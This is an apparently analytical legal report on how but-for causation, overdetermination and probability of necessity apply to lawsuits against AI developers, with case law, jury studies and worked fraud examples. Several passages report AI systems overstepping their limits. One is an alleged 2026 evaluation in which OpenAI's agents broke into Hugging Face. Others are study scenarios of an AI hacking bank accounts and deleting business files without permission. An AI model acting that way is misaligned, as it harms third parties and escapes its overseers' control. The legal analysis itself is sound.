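*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to a ruling on what counts as a defect. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed almost all of the case to proceed, a decision that Garcia's side welcomed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

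The judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas and expressions in it. In applying the but-for test, a court could therefore imagine an app that checked users' ages, for example, but it could not treat the ideas in the chatbot's messages as the defect to remove. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury compared what happened with what would have happened without the alleged defects.

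*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. If the wrong is a false statement, the natural baseline is the same product with an accurate statement. In many states, an attorney general can also seek penalties for deceptive claims without proving that the claims injured anyone, so the but-for test matters much less.

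The eight suits also cite a July 2026 security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. On November 16, California sued over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

That allegation calls for a comparison in which OpenAI runs the same evaluation with adequate safeguards. If those safeguards would have kept the agents from reaching the outside world, the break-in would not have happened, and causation looks fairly simple. If the claim is that OpenAI should never have run the evaluation, the comparison is a world without it. In either case, OpenAI could hardly argue that a rival's model would have done the same thing, because no outsider had asked for the break-in and looked for a tool to carry it out.

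Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely on the ground that it acted autonomously. The law still allows other evidence about causation, so a developer can argue that reasonable care would not have prevented what the system did.

### How lay people imagine the missing AI

Jurors have to imagine what would otherwise have happened, and experiments suggest that they may not do this as the law intends. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the likelihood of the losses at 16 out of 100 without the AI's contribution and 38 without the user's. They also rated the AI as more of a cause than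 the user, at 80 compared with 42.

If we rate the losses that did occur at 100, removing the AI lowers the rating by 84 points and removing the user lowers it by 62. These reductions can add up to more than 100, in this case 146, because when two contributions are both necessary, each can be responsible for the whole difference. But-for causation therefore can't by itself divide a loss into shares.

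The low rating without the AI suggests that most participants imagined little in its place. They presumably did not expect the user to hack the banks alone or to find another system to do it. The higher rating without the user may mean that some imagined another person giving the AI a similar instruction. Carro and Lagnado asked only about each party's absence and left participants to decide who or what would replace that party.

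In a second study, Carro and Lagnado changed how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user as more of a cause (82 against 62) and far more blameworthy (87 against 47). Yet their ratings of how likely the losses would have been without each party did not differ significantly. People therefore don't judge causes by the but-for test alone. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains much of the difference, since participants gave more weight to whoever chose the harmful means. In a later experiment, adding the developer to the story reduced how much participants attributed to the user, but not to the AI.

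None of this involved a breach in the legal sense. A court would ask whether the developer should have prevented the hacking and whether a reasonable safeguard would have worked. A juror who considers only what would have happened without the AI hasn't answered either question.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a study that was closer to a trial. They recruited 199 Americans online and taught them simplified versions of the legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

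In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The AI received some fault in 9.5% of judgments about the weight-loss plan, the lowest rate of any story, and in 39.6% of those about the manuscript, the highest. When the AI was no longer an option, its share of the fault often went to someone other than the company. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants now gave the victim or the user noticeably more fault than before.

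Some of that increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. Three participants initially divided fault for the leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows where they put the AI's 15%. The last column applies their answers to a loss of $100,000 in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault.

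| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved fault toward the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

After allowing for a proportional increase, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra fault going to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Participants worked alone from short descriptions, so real jurors might reason differently after hearing lawyers and debating each other. In a third round, some participants learned of legal thresholds at which a small change in the fault percentages could greatly change who paid, but they rarely moved their answers across them.

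One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted business files without checking with anyone, and saw no separate reason to blame the company, which had not been directly involved in the deletion. A juror who reasoned this way could miss the comparison that the law requires. A court would ask whether a careful company would have made the system request permission before deleting anything.

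## When another source would have been enough

OpenAI's statement that Adam Raine also got information from another AI service is one form of a defense that developers can raise in many cases, that the person would have got the information elsewhere. The defense covers two situations. In the first, which lawyers call overdetermination, the person used both sources, and either alone would have been enough to produce the harm. In the second, the person used only one source, though the other was available. Under the but-for test, the company is not a cause of the harm in either situation, because the harm would have occurred without its contribution. Courts have often rejected that result, but for different reasons in the two situations.

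### Two fires

The standard example of overdetermination is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson sued the railroad after fire destroyed his property during a severe drought in October 1918. He blamed a bog fire that he said one of the railroad's engines had started. The railroad presented evidence of other fires and asked the judge to tell the jury that the railroad owed nothing if nobody was responsible for those fires and they would have destroyed the property anyway.

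The judge refused. He told the jurors that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire, they should decide whether the bog fire was still a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. They awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It pointed out that when the fires of two railroads merge, both railroads are liable even if either fire alone would have caused the damage, and it was not prepared to excuse a railroad because the second fire was nobody's fault. The court doubted that the evidence raised the issue, so it based the rule on facts it only assumed.

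The railroad had relied on *Cook*, a Wisconsin case from 1898. Under *Cook*, the railroad owes nothing if the second fire is innocent, but if both fires are somebody's fault, each wrongdoer owes the whole loss. *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co*, a later Wisconsin case, quotes *Cook* as reasoning that each is liable because nobody can separate one wrongdoer's damage from the other's. The best argument for treating an innocent fire differently is that the owner would have lost his house that day even if nobody had been at fault, so compensation would leave him better off than he would have been without the wrong. The argument for *Anderson* is that the railroad's fire did burn the house, and the railroad should not be excused because another fire happened to be burning too.

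Courts that follow section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts treat each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) reads this as firmly adopting the *Anderson* position. An AI company therefore couldn't escape liability merely because the victim also relied on a website that contained an honest mistake. Section 27 doesn't cover how damages are divided. Sebok explains that a later part of the Restatement, on remedies, makes two wrongdoers in this position liable for all or part of the damages.

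### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Section 27 counts a fire as a cause even if it wasn't necessary for the harm, but doesn't explain why. Richard Wright offered an explanation in the 1985 article discussed in the last section. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. The condition need not be necessary for the result itself.

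Suppose the woman who wanted to know whether a cold remedy was safe with her blood-pressure medicine asked two companies' chatbots and got a wrong yes from both. Either answer alone would have persuaded her. Wright's test is as follows.

1. State the result, which is that she fell ill from the combination.
2. List what was actually the case. She was taking the blood-pressure medicine, she had the cold remedy at home, she would take it on one assurance, the first chatbot gave that assurance, and so did the second.
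3. Pick a set that includes the first chatbot's answer and is sufficient for the illness. The medicine, the remedy, her willingness and the first answer will do.
4. Take the first answer out of that set. What remains is not sufficient, because nothing left in the set would have persuaded her.

The first chatbot's answer is therefore a cause. The first company can't rely on the second answer at step 4, because that answer was never in the set. The second chatbot's answer is also a cause, by the same reasoning with the answers swapped.

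The test also covers contributions too small to be enough alone. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Each company can say that the other four would have made him ill anyway. Section 27's wording doesn't quite fit, because no single mine was sufficient. Under Wright's test, the first and second mines are sufficient together, and both are necessary to that pair. Each mine belongs to four such pairs, so each is a cause. The Restatement's commentary reaches the same result for three people who lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, when any two would have been enough.

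This supports Williams and colleagues' warning that several developers could be liable when their models all contribute to one victim's injury, as with fake intimate images. It gives less support to the idea that a rival's mere presence on the market creates shared liability, because the worker breathed the dust at all five mines, while a person who makes a fake image does not use every model on sale.

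One weakness of Wright's test is that it can count almost anything as a cause. If it takes a million gallons to cause a flood and two million arrive, a single bucket of that water is a necessary part of some set of exactly a million gallons. The Restatement has a separate rule for this, which excuses people whose share of a sufficient set was trivial.

The Minnesota statute behind *Anderson* made railroads liable for fires set by their engines whether or not they had been careless, so the comparison removed the whole fire. But in a negligence claim, the comparison corrects only the breach. Suppose the first company was careless because it didn't check a published list of drug combinations. A careful chatbot would have told the woman that the mixture was dangerous. She would then have had two conflicting answers, and she might well have called a pharmacist. If she would have called, the first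 company's breach passes the ordinary but-for test, and she doesn't need a special rule.

### The boy who was already falling

In the second situation, the alternative never happened. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932) concerned a 14-year-old boy sitting on a girder about 19 feet above the floor of a bridge. He leaned over, lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The wires normally carried no current during the day, but this one did, and it electrocuted him. If the wire had been dead or out of reach, he would probably have fallen.

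The court let the case go to a jury. According to Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, a summary for law students, the electrocution was the cause of his death whether the fall would have killed or crippled him, and the fall affected the damages instead. If it would have killed him, his remaining life would have been too short to have a money value, and the company owed compensation only for any conscious suffering from the shock. If it would have crippled him, the company owed what he could have earned as an injured person.

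Wright's test explains why. The fall did not kill the boy, so a fatal landing was not one of the conditions that actually existed and cannot belong to any sufficient set. The same reasoning excludes an unused website or rival chatbot. The case for counting either as a cause may be even weaker, because the boy had already lost his balance, while a chatbot that nobody has opened has done nothing.

It is harder to decide whether the unused alternative should reduce what the company pays. *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires* (Dillof 2014) starts from a case on which lawyers agree. A taxi driver negligently kills a teacher whose incurable cancer would have ended his career in six months, and the driver owes only six months of lost wages. In a disputed variant, the teacher is healthy, the accident disables him, and the ship he was about to board sinks with everyone on it. Dillof argues, against the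 majority, that the sinking should also reduce the damages, provided the victim would have suffered the very same harm without the defendant's wrong.

He limits the argument to innocent threats, those that arise naturally or from conduct that is not a legal wrong. It therefore doesn't support a deduction in the $40,000 fraud from the start of this report. Using the website's template or the rival chatbot would have been a second attempt at the same crime, so neither threat is innocent, even if the website did nothing wrong. With the deduction, the first chatbot's developer would owe $35,000 if the fraudster would otherwise have used the template, and nothing if he would have used the rival chatbot.

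There is a good reason not to reduce damages when the fallback would also have been wrongful. If the rival would have been just as careless in producing the email, a deduction would leave the victim with nothing from the first developer, and the victim could not recover from the rival either, because it never wrote an email. Dillof's argument would, however, reduce damages for the woman with the cold remedy if she would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who would have given the same wrong advice without being careless.

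Under the plain but-for test, the woman's claim over the chatbot's release fails if she would otherwise have asked a rival company's chatbot, as explained in the last section. Not every court will agree, because one that focuses on the answer she actually received could reach the opposite conclusion on the same evidence.

### Holding the unused option fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this reasoning in a definition of causation, which Beckers and colleagues used as the basis for their account of harm. In its simplest version, which Halpern published in 2015, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the event, with some other facts held as they really were, would have changed the outcome. If the outcome would have changed only when several events were changed together, the cause is the smallest such combination.

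Suppose the woman asked only the first chatbot but would have turned to a rival if it had refused. Let A be 1 if the first chatbot gives the wrong answer, B be 1 if she gets the same wrong answer from the rival, and I be 1 if she falls ill. Then

B = 1 − A

I = max(A, B)

In reality, she received the first answer, did not ask the rival and fell ill (A = 1, B = 0, I = 1). The but-for test sets A to 0 and lets the other variables change as a result. B becomes 1 and she still falls ill, so under this test the first answer is not a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold B at its actual value of 0 when we set A to 0. She then stays well, so the first answer is a cause. The same equations describe *Dillon* if A is the shock, B is a fatal landing and I is the boy's death.

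If she read both answers before deciding, A and B are both 1. Changing A while holding B at 1 makes no difference. She stays well only if both change, so the pair is the cause and each answer is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition allowed B to take a value it did not actually have, which makes each answer a cause by itself.

| Test | She relied on both answers | She used only the first chatbot |
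|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither answer is a cause | The first answer is not a cause |
| Wright's test | Each answer is a cause | The first answer is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | The two answers together are the cause | The first answer is a cause |

The timing of the chats determines which column applies. If she had already taken the remedy when she asked the second chatbot, its answer came too late to contribute. Chat records usually include timestamps, so the order of events may be easier to establish than which of two fires reached a house first.

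The formal definition has its own weakness, because its result depends on which variables the analyst chooses. If a model contains only the first answer and the illness, with a note that she would have fallen ill regardless, the first answer does not count as a cause. The analyst can't hold the competing cause fixed because the model doesn't include it.

### The case for insisting on but-for

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) is the strongest authority on the other side. Joshua Banka bought heroin from Marcus Burrage and died after a binge that also included marijuana and oxycodone. Federal law imposes a minimum of 20 years in prison on a dealer when death "results from" use of the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause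 was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

The Supreme Court reversed that conviction without dissent. Justice Scalia's opinion compares the case to baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run, but nobody would say a 5–2 win results from a home run early in the game. Scalia also objected that a contributing-cause test has no clear limit. The government could not say how much a drug had to contribute, and the Court asked whether making death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%.

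That objection is serious for lawsuits over AI. Someone planning a crime may use three chatbots, a textbook and a forum, and an expert may be able to say only that each of them helped. If helping is enough to count as a cause, then every developer whose chatbot they used is a cause of the crime, however little they learned from it.

The holding in *Burrage* is limited, however. The Court was interpreting a criminal statute, and in a criminal case the prosecution must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt and judges resolve ambiguous statutes in the defendant's favor. One expert said that Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, which might have been enough to show but-for causation under the lower standard of proof in a civil case. The Court also did not reject *Anderson*. It expressly left open the rule for cases where each cause is sufficient on its own,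 because no expert said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

Some civil courts have also moved toward but-for causation. The highest court in Massachusetts made it the standard in most cases, including those with several alleged causes, but kept a special instruction for the rare cases in which each cause was enough on its own (Garmisa 2021). The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) described the multiple-sufficient-causes rule as seldom used and noted calls for the American Law Institute to abandon it. A plaintiff who needs the rule in an AI case should expect the defendant to dispute whether it applies.

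### When nobody can tell whose product it was

Courts have gone further for some injuries with many possible sources. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case, concerned DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Years later, it caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and the daughters couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed a daughter to sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

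*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) was about workers with mesothelioma whom several employers had carelessly exposed to asbestos. Medical science could not identify which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. A later ruling limited each employer's liability to its share of the loss, but Parliament quickly restored liability for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

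These two cases concern missing evidence rather than overdetermination. Each DES daughter's injury came from one company's pills, and the problem was to find out which company. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation more important in practice than *Sindell*, and concludes from both that courts often relax the ordinary rules when those rules would shut out a whole class of people with plausible claims.

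The rules could reach AI developers if several conditions held. One is that the victim, through no fault of her own, cannot identify the model. This will seldom happen with a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can log its use, but it is much more likely with a model that anyone can download. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack may then struggle to show which model the attacker used, which gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier kind of release. Making developers pay damages in proportion to their market share would weaken that incentive.

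The *Fairchild* rule would probably also require every possible source to be at fault. Every employer in that case had breached its duty, and a court would hesitate to extend the rule to a case where the most likely source was a textbook published without fault.

The products would also have to carry similar risks, which is the hardest condition to meet. DES was the same drug whoever made it, but models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Suppose three downloadable models have 60%, 30% and 10% of users. The first two comply with 10% of criminal requests, while the third has no safeguards and complies with 90%. If criminals choose models as other users do, the third model accounts for half of the criminal requests that succeed (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, out of a total of 0.18). For a loss of $1 million, its developer would owe $100,000 if liability were divided by market share, but $500,000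 if it were divided by risk. If criminals seek out the weakest safeguards, even $500,000 is too little. A fair rule would need shares of risk, which are much harder to measure than downloads.

The American Law Institute may give courts some guidance. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that aims to draw principles for AI from existing tort law. Ramakrishnan is one of the project's participants.

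### Acts that make no difference

These doctrines raise the moral question of why anyone should answer for an act that changed nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

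To exclude bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two developers release equally dangerous models and a criminal could use either, that group contains both. Neither developer could have prevented the harm by holding back alone, but on Parfit's view each may still have acted wrongly. *Burrage* quotes a similar rule from a leading treatise on torts, under which each person's conduct is a cause if the group's combined conduct was necessary for the harm and the but-for test would excuse every member. No court had approved that wording by 1984, and the Supreme Court declined to adopt it.

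Frank Jackson, another philosopher, replied that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the right thing. When a line of cars is going too fast, it would be best if everyone slowed down. But a driver who slows down alone may cause a crash, so each should keep pace. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has the same structure.

Jackson's reply is convincing when restraint by one party would do harm and the others won't change. It is less convincing for a developer that could easily keep a filter with little burden on anyone. Jackson also treats the other drivers' speed as fixed, which is harder to justify when there are only a few drivers and each is watching the rest.

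### The same frauds under two methods

The rival-based clauses in company frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, but fraud offers enough cases to show where their reasoning differs from the law's. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each try to trick a different company. Of those who use one developer's chatbot, 30% succeed, compared with 29% of those who use a rival's. The developer drops its filter because the rival has none. Now 600 fraudsters use the developer's chatbot and 400 use the rival's, so 180 of the first group and 116 of the second succeed, 296 in total. If the developer had kept a perfect filter and everyone had switched to the rival, 290 would have succeeded, six fewer.

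A rival-based risk assessment attributes only the difference, six frauds, to the developer. A court that disregards unused alternatives would treat the developer's chatbot as a cause of all 180 frauds in which someone used it, while a court that applies the plain but-for test might find that it caused none of them, because each victim would probably have lost the money to the same fraudster using the rival chatbot. The law therefore diverges most from the risk assessment when the fraudster could have used a rival but didn't. If a fraudster used both chatbots and either would have been enough, each is a cause under section 27, even though the second still added almost nothing under the assessment.

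The 180 victims would also have to prove that dropping the filter was careless. The developer could cite its six frauds again here, because reasonable care depends partly on how much good a precaution would do, and this one would have done little. But if that were always a complete defense, two careless companies could each avoid liability indefinitely by pointing to the other. American courts have long been wary of this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though hardly any other tug owners supplied radios.

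## From group evidence to a single case, with one example under every baseline

A company that sues over a fraud must show what one particular fraudster would have done without the chatbot, or without the developer's carelessness. An uplift trial measures only group averages, but its two success rates limit the possible answers.

A court needs to know the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that occurred would not have occurred without the suspected cause. In a civil case, this probability usually has to exceed 50%. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what can be learned about it from different kinds of data.

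### What two success rates reveal

Suppose people in a randomized trial attempt a simulated fraud. Of 100 people with a chatbot, 40 succeed, and of 100 with only web search, 10 do. Because chance decided who got the chatbot, about 10 of the first 100 would also have succeeded with only web search. Even if all 10 are among the 40 who succeeded with the chatbot, the other 30 needed it. The probability that a successful fraudster in this group needed the chatbot is therefore at least 30/40, or 75%.

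If p1 is the success rate with AI and p0 the rate without it, the general formula is

probability of necessity ≥ (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the ratio p1/p0, which epidemiologists call the relative risk. If p0 is larger than p1, the formula gives a negative number, so the lower limit is zero.

The probability equals this minimum if the AI never turns a success into a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. Suppose instead that the chatbot misleads 4 of the 10 people who would have succeeded with web search. Then only 6 of the 40 successful fraudsters would have succeeded with web search alone, so 34 of them, or 85%, needed the chatbot. For the same success rates, a model that causes some people to fail is more likely to have been necessary for those who succeed with it.

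Real models do mislead people. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task.

A cause can reduce harm overall and still be necessary in most of the cases where harm follows it. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example with two equally large groups. A treatment raises the chance of an outcome from 10% to 40% in the first group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the second. If 100 people from each group receive the treatment, 50 have the outcome, compared with 90 if nobody had received it. But at least 30 of the 40 cases in the first group would not have occurred without the treatment, so the probability of necessity across all 50 cases is at least 60%. The minimum calculated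 from the overall rates alone would be zero.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

The formula exceeds 50% exactly when the ratio exceeds 2, because 1 − 1/2 is one half. Courts have turned this into a rule of thumb for diseases with several possible causes. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was more likely than not the cause of a given vaccinated person's illness.

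Some courts go further and require a doubling of the risk. Zhang, Wang and Miao cite a 2004 decision in litigation over silicone breast implants, in which a federal court in California required a doubling as proof that implants had caused a particular woman's disease. The formula doesn't support this requirement, because it gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. A ratio below 2 therefore doesn't show that causation is unlikely, though a ratio above 2 is enough if the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it.

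The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has been the rule's best-known critic. The formula gives the excess share of cases. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) wrote that equating this share with the probability of causation was one of the most common errors among expert witnesses. The error had become so widespread that it had entered court precedents and legislation.

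One objection that Greenland developed with James Robins concerns timing. Suppose 10 of 100 unexposed people and 15 of 100 exposed people have a disease by age 70. The ratio is 1.5, so the formula gives 33%. But the exposure may have brought the disease forward by several years in everyone who was going to get it. In that case it affected all 15, including the 10 who would have been ill by 70 anyway.

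In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) warn that studies of most chronic adult diseases can't distinguish cases that occurred earlier from cases that would not otherwise have occurred. They add that a defendant who only hastened an injury owes less in damages than one who caused it outright. AI could easily hasten harm in the same way. If a model let every attacker finish in March instead of September, a trial that counted successes at the end of the year would show no difference.

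An average can also hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an overall ratio of about 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population with a ratio of 1.1 for everyone else. The minimum probability is 80% for a person in the first group and 9% for anyone else. A chatbot might similarly give a lot of help to a fraudster who writes poor English and almost none to a fluent one.

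Evidence about an individual can raise the probability that exposure caused their disease by ruling out other causes. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 normally get a disease, 5 of them for genetic reasons, and exposure adds another 5, so the risk ratio is 1.5. If an exposed patient's genes are not responsible, the remaining cases are 5 from other causes and 5 from the exposure, and the probability rises from 33% to 50%. Green and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some courts accept ratios below 2.

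A post on Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, defends the rule. It concedes that the objections may be true but argues that the burden of proof remains on whoever makes the claim. If there is serious evidence that a substance affects one group differently, researchers can study that group and calculate a ratio for it. This is a fair answer to a plaintiff who offers only a low ratio, but a poor reason to dismiss one who has other evidence, such as messages in which the fraudster complains about his English.

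The commentary to section 28 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, takes roughly this middle position. A ratio above 2 allows a plaintiff to reach the jury, but a rule that requires one is "usually inappropriate". Depending on the other evidence, a smaller increase may be enough or a larger one too little. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise treats the figure as a minimum that courts should weigh alongside all the other evidence.

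### What a ratio of 1.42 would prove

The Active Site trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30%. If a crime had depended on one such task and the criminal resembled the participants, this evidence alone would not show that he probably needed the models.

The estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which puts the minimum between zero and 62%, so the trial can't rule out a minimum above one half. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32, which gives 24%. The same people tend to succeed at several tasks, so the tasks aren't independent. Someone who assumed they were and cubed 1.42 would get a ratio of 2.9 and a probability of 65%, which would lead to a verdict that the trial doesn't support.

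Real crimes differ from trial tasks in ways that can raise or lower the figure. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could pick materials from an inventory, whereas a criminal has to obtain these things. This need not change the probability. If only half of criminals can get the equipment, with or without AI, both success rates fall by half and their ratio stays the same. The number of extra crimes also falls by half, which matters to a regulator but not to a court judging a past crime. If the model also helps people find suppliers, however, the ratio rises.

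Criminals can also ask a knowledgeable friend or keep trying for a year, while the trial banned outside help and ended after eight weeks. Outside help and more time would probably raise the success rate without AI, which would lower the ratio if the rate with AI rose proportionally less. Newer models may help more than those of 2025, or less if their safeguards work.

The largest problem is that criminals choose their own tools. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who take the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who don't. The formula gives only 12.5%, so the manufacturer seems safe from liability. But among patients who decide for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoid it.

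The two sets of figures together prove the plaintiff's case, even though the drug looks even safer in the second set. According to the trial, 1.4% of patients would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. All 28 are accounted for by deaths among the 1,000 patients who avoided it. So both people who took the drug and died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so everyone who chose it would otherwise have lived.

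Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but fraudsters could sort themselves in a similar way. Suppose the people who choose a chatbot still succeed 40% of the time with it. If they are mostly poor writers who would succeed only 2% of the time with web search, instead of the trial's 10%, the minimum rises from 75% to 95%. If they are mostly practiced criminals who would succeed 25% of the time with web search, the minimum falls to 37.5%. A court would need information about real users to know which case is closer to the truth.

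### One fraud under each baseline

A fraudster uses a developer's chatbot to pose as a supplier, and a printing company sends him $50,000. The company sues, alleging that the developer carelessly left out a filter for such requests. Suppose that in sound trials, people like this fraudster succeeded 40% of the time with the developer's model, 30% with a rival's model and 10% with web search alone.

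We also need the success rate with a reasonable filter in place. Suppose the filter would refuse every fraudster, and 80% of them would then turn to the rival and 20% to web search. Their success rate would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%.

In the lower half of the table, the only change is that the rival's model is as good as the developer's. It therefore also gives a 40% success rate, and the success rate with the filter becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%.

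| Success with the rival's model | Baseline | Success in the baseline | Increase in percentage points | Ratio | Minimum probability of necessity | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Web search alone | 10% | 30 | 4.00 | 75% | Yes |
| 30% | The rival's model | 30% | 10 | 1.33 | 25% | No |
| 30% | The same model with a filter | 26% | 14 | 1.54 | 35% | No |
| 40% | Web search alone | 10% | 30 | 4.00 | 75% | Yes |
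| 40% | The rival's model | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | No |
| 40% | The same model with a filter | 34% | 6 | 1.18 | 15% | No |

The fraudster succeeds 40% of the time with the developer's model in every row. Only the comparison with web search alone shows that he probably needed the AI. The printing company's claim is about the missing filter, so it depends on the third row, which doesn't show that the missing filter probably made the difference. The fourfold increase over web search alone is relevant to a claim about AI models in general, though the company's lawyers might be tempted to show it to the jury.

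In the lower half, each developer can truthfully claim zero marginal risk relative to the other. Together the two models add 30 percentage points, because success would fall to 10% if neither existed.

The 35% depends heavily on where refused users go. If half of them turned to the rival and half to web search, the success rate with the filter would be 20% and the minimum would be 50%. The company would therefore pass the test if fewer than half turned to the rival. Some users might also give up the fraud. If 50% turned to the rival, 20% used web search and 30% gave up, the success rate would fall to 17% and the minimum would rise to 57.5%.

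A weaker filter has the opposite effect. If it stopped only half of the fraudsters, success would be 33%, midway between 40% and 26%, and the minimum would be 17.5%. An uplift trial that compares a model with web search doesn't measure how strong the filter is or what people do after the filter refuses them. A trial designed for this lawsuit would give one group the filtered model and let them use any other resource after a refusal.

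All these figures concern but-for causation. Under Wright's sufficient-set test, a court would count the chatbot's email as a cause regardless of what the unused rival could have done. Evidence about this fraudster could also change the result. For instance, if the rival had banned him, web search would have been his only fallback and the relevant minimum would be 75%.

The 50% line has odd effects when there are many victims. Suppose 100 fraudsters use the unfiltered model and 40 of them each steal $50,000, for a total of $2 million. If 35% is the true probability and not just the minimum, the missing filter accounts for 14 of the frauds, or $700,000. But each of the 40 victims can show only a 35% probability that the missing filter caused their loss, so the developer would pay nothing. At 51% it would pay the full $2 million, although about half of the victims would have lost their money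 anyway.

If courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability, each victim would receive $17,500 and the developer would pay $700,000. Green and colleagues name the federal judge Richard Posner as a leading advocate of this approach, but as of 2011 they had found no court that had adopted it in toxic substance cases.

### When the plaintiff cannot prove the baseline

The printing company is unlikely to know where refused users go. A plaintiff who can't prove causation ordinarily loses, but courts have made several exceptions, each for a different gap in the evidence.

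Many American courts make an exception for warnings. They presume that an injured person would have followed a warning she never received, because she can rarely prove it. Ramakrishnan describes this "heeding presumption" as a way for plaintiffs to reach a jury on fairly weak evidence. It would help the woman who took a cold remedy with her blood-pressure medicine, because the uncertain part of her claim was whether she would have called a pharmacist. The company could respond with evidence that she habitually ignored such warnings. She would also still have to prove part of the baseline, namely that the pharmacist would not have given her the same wrong advice.

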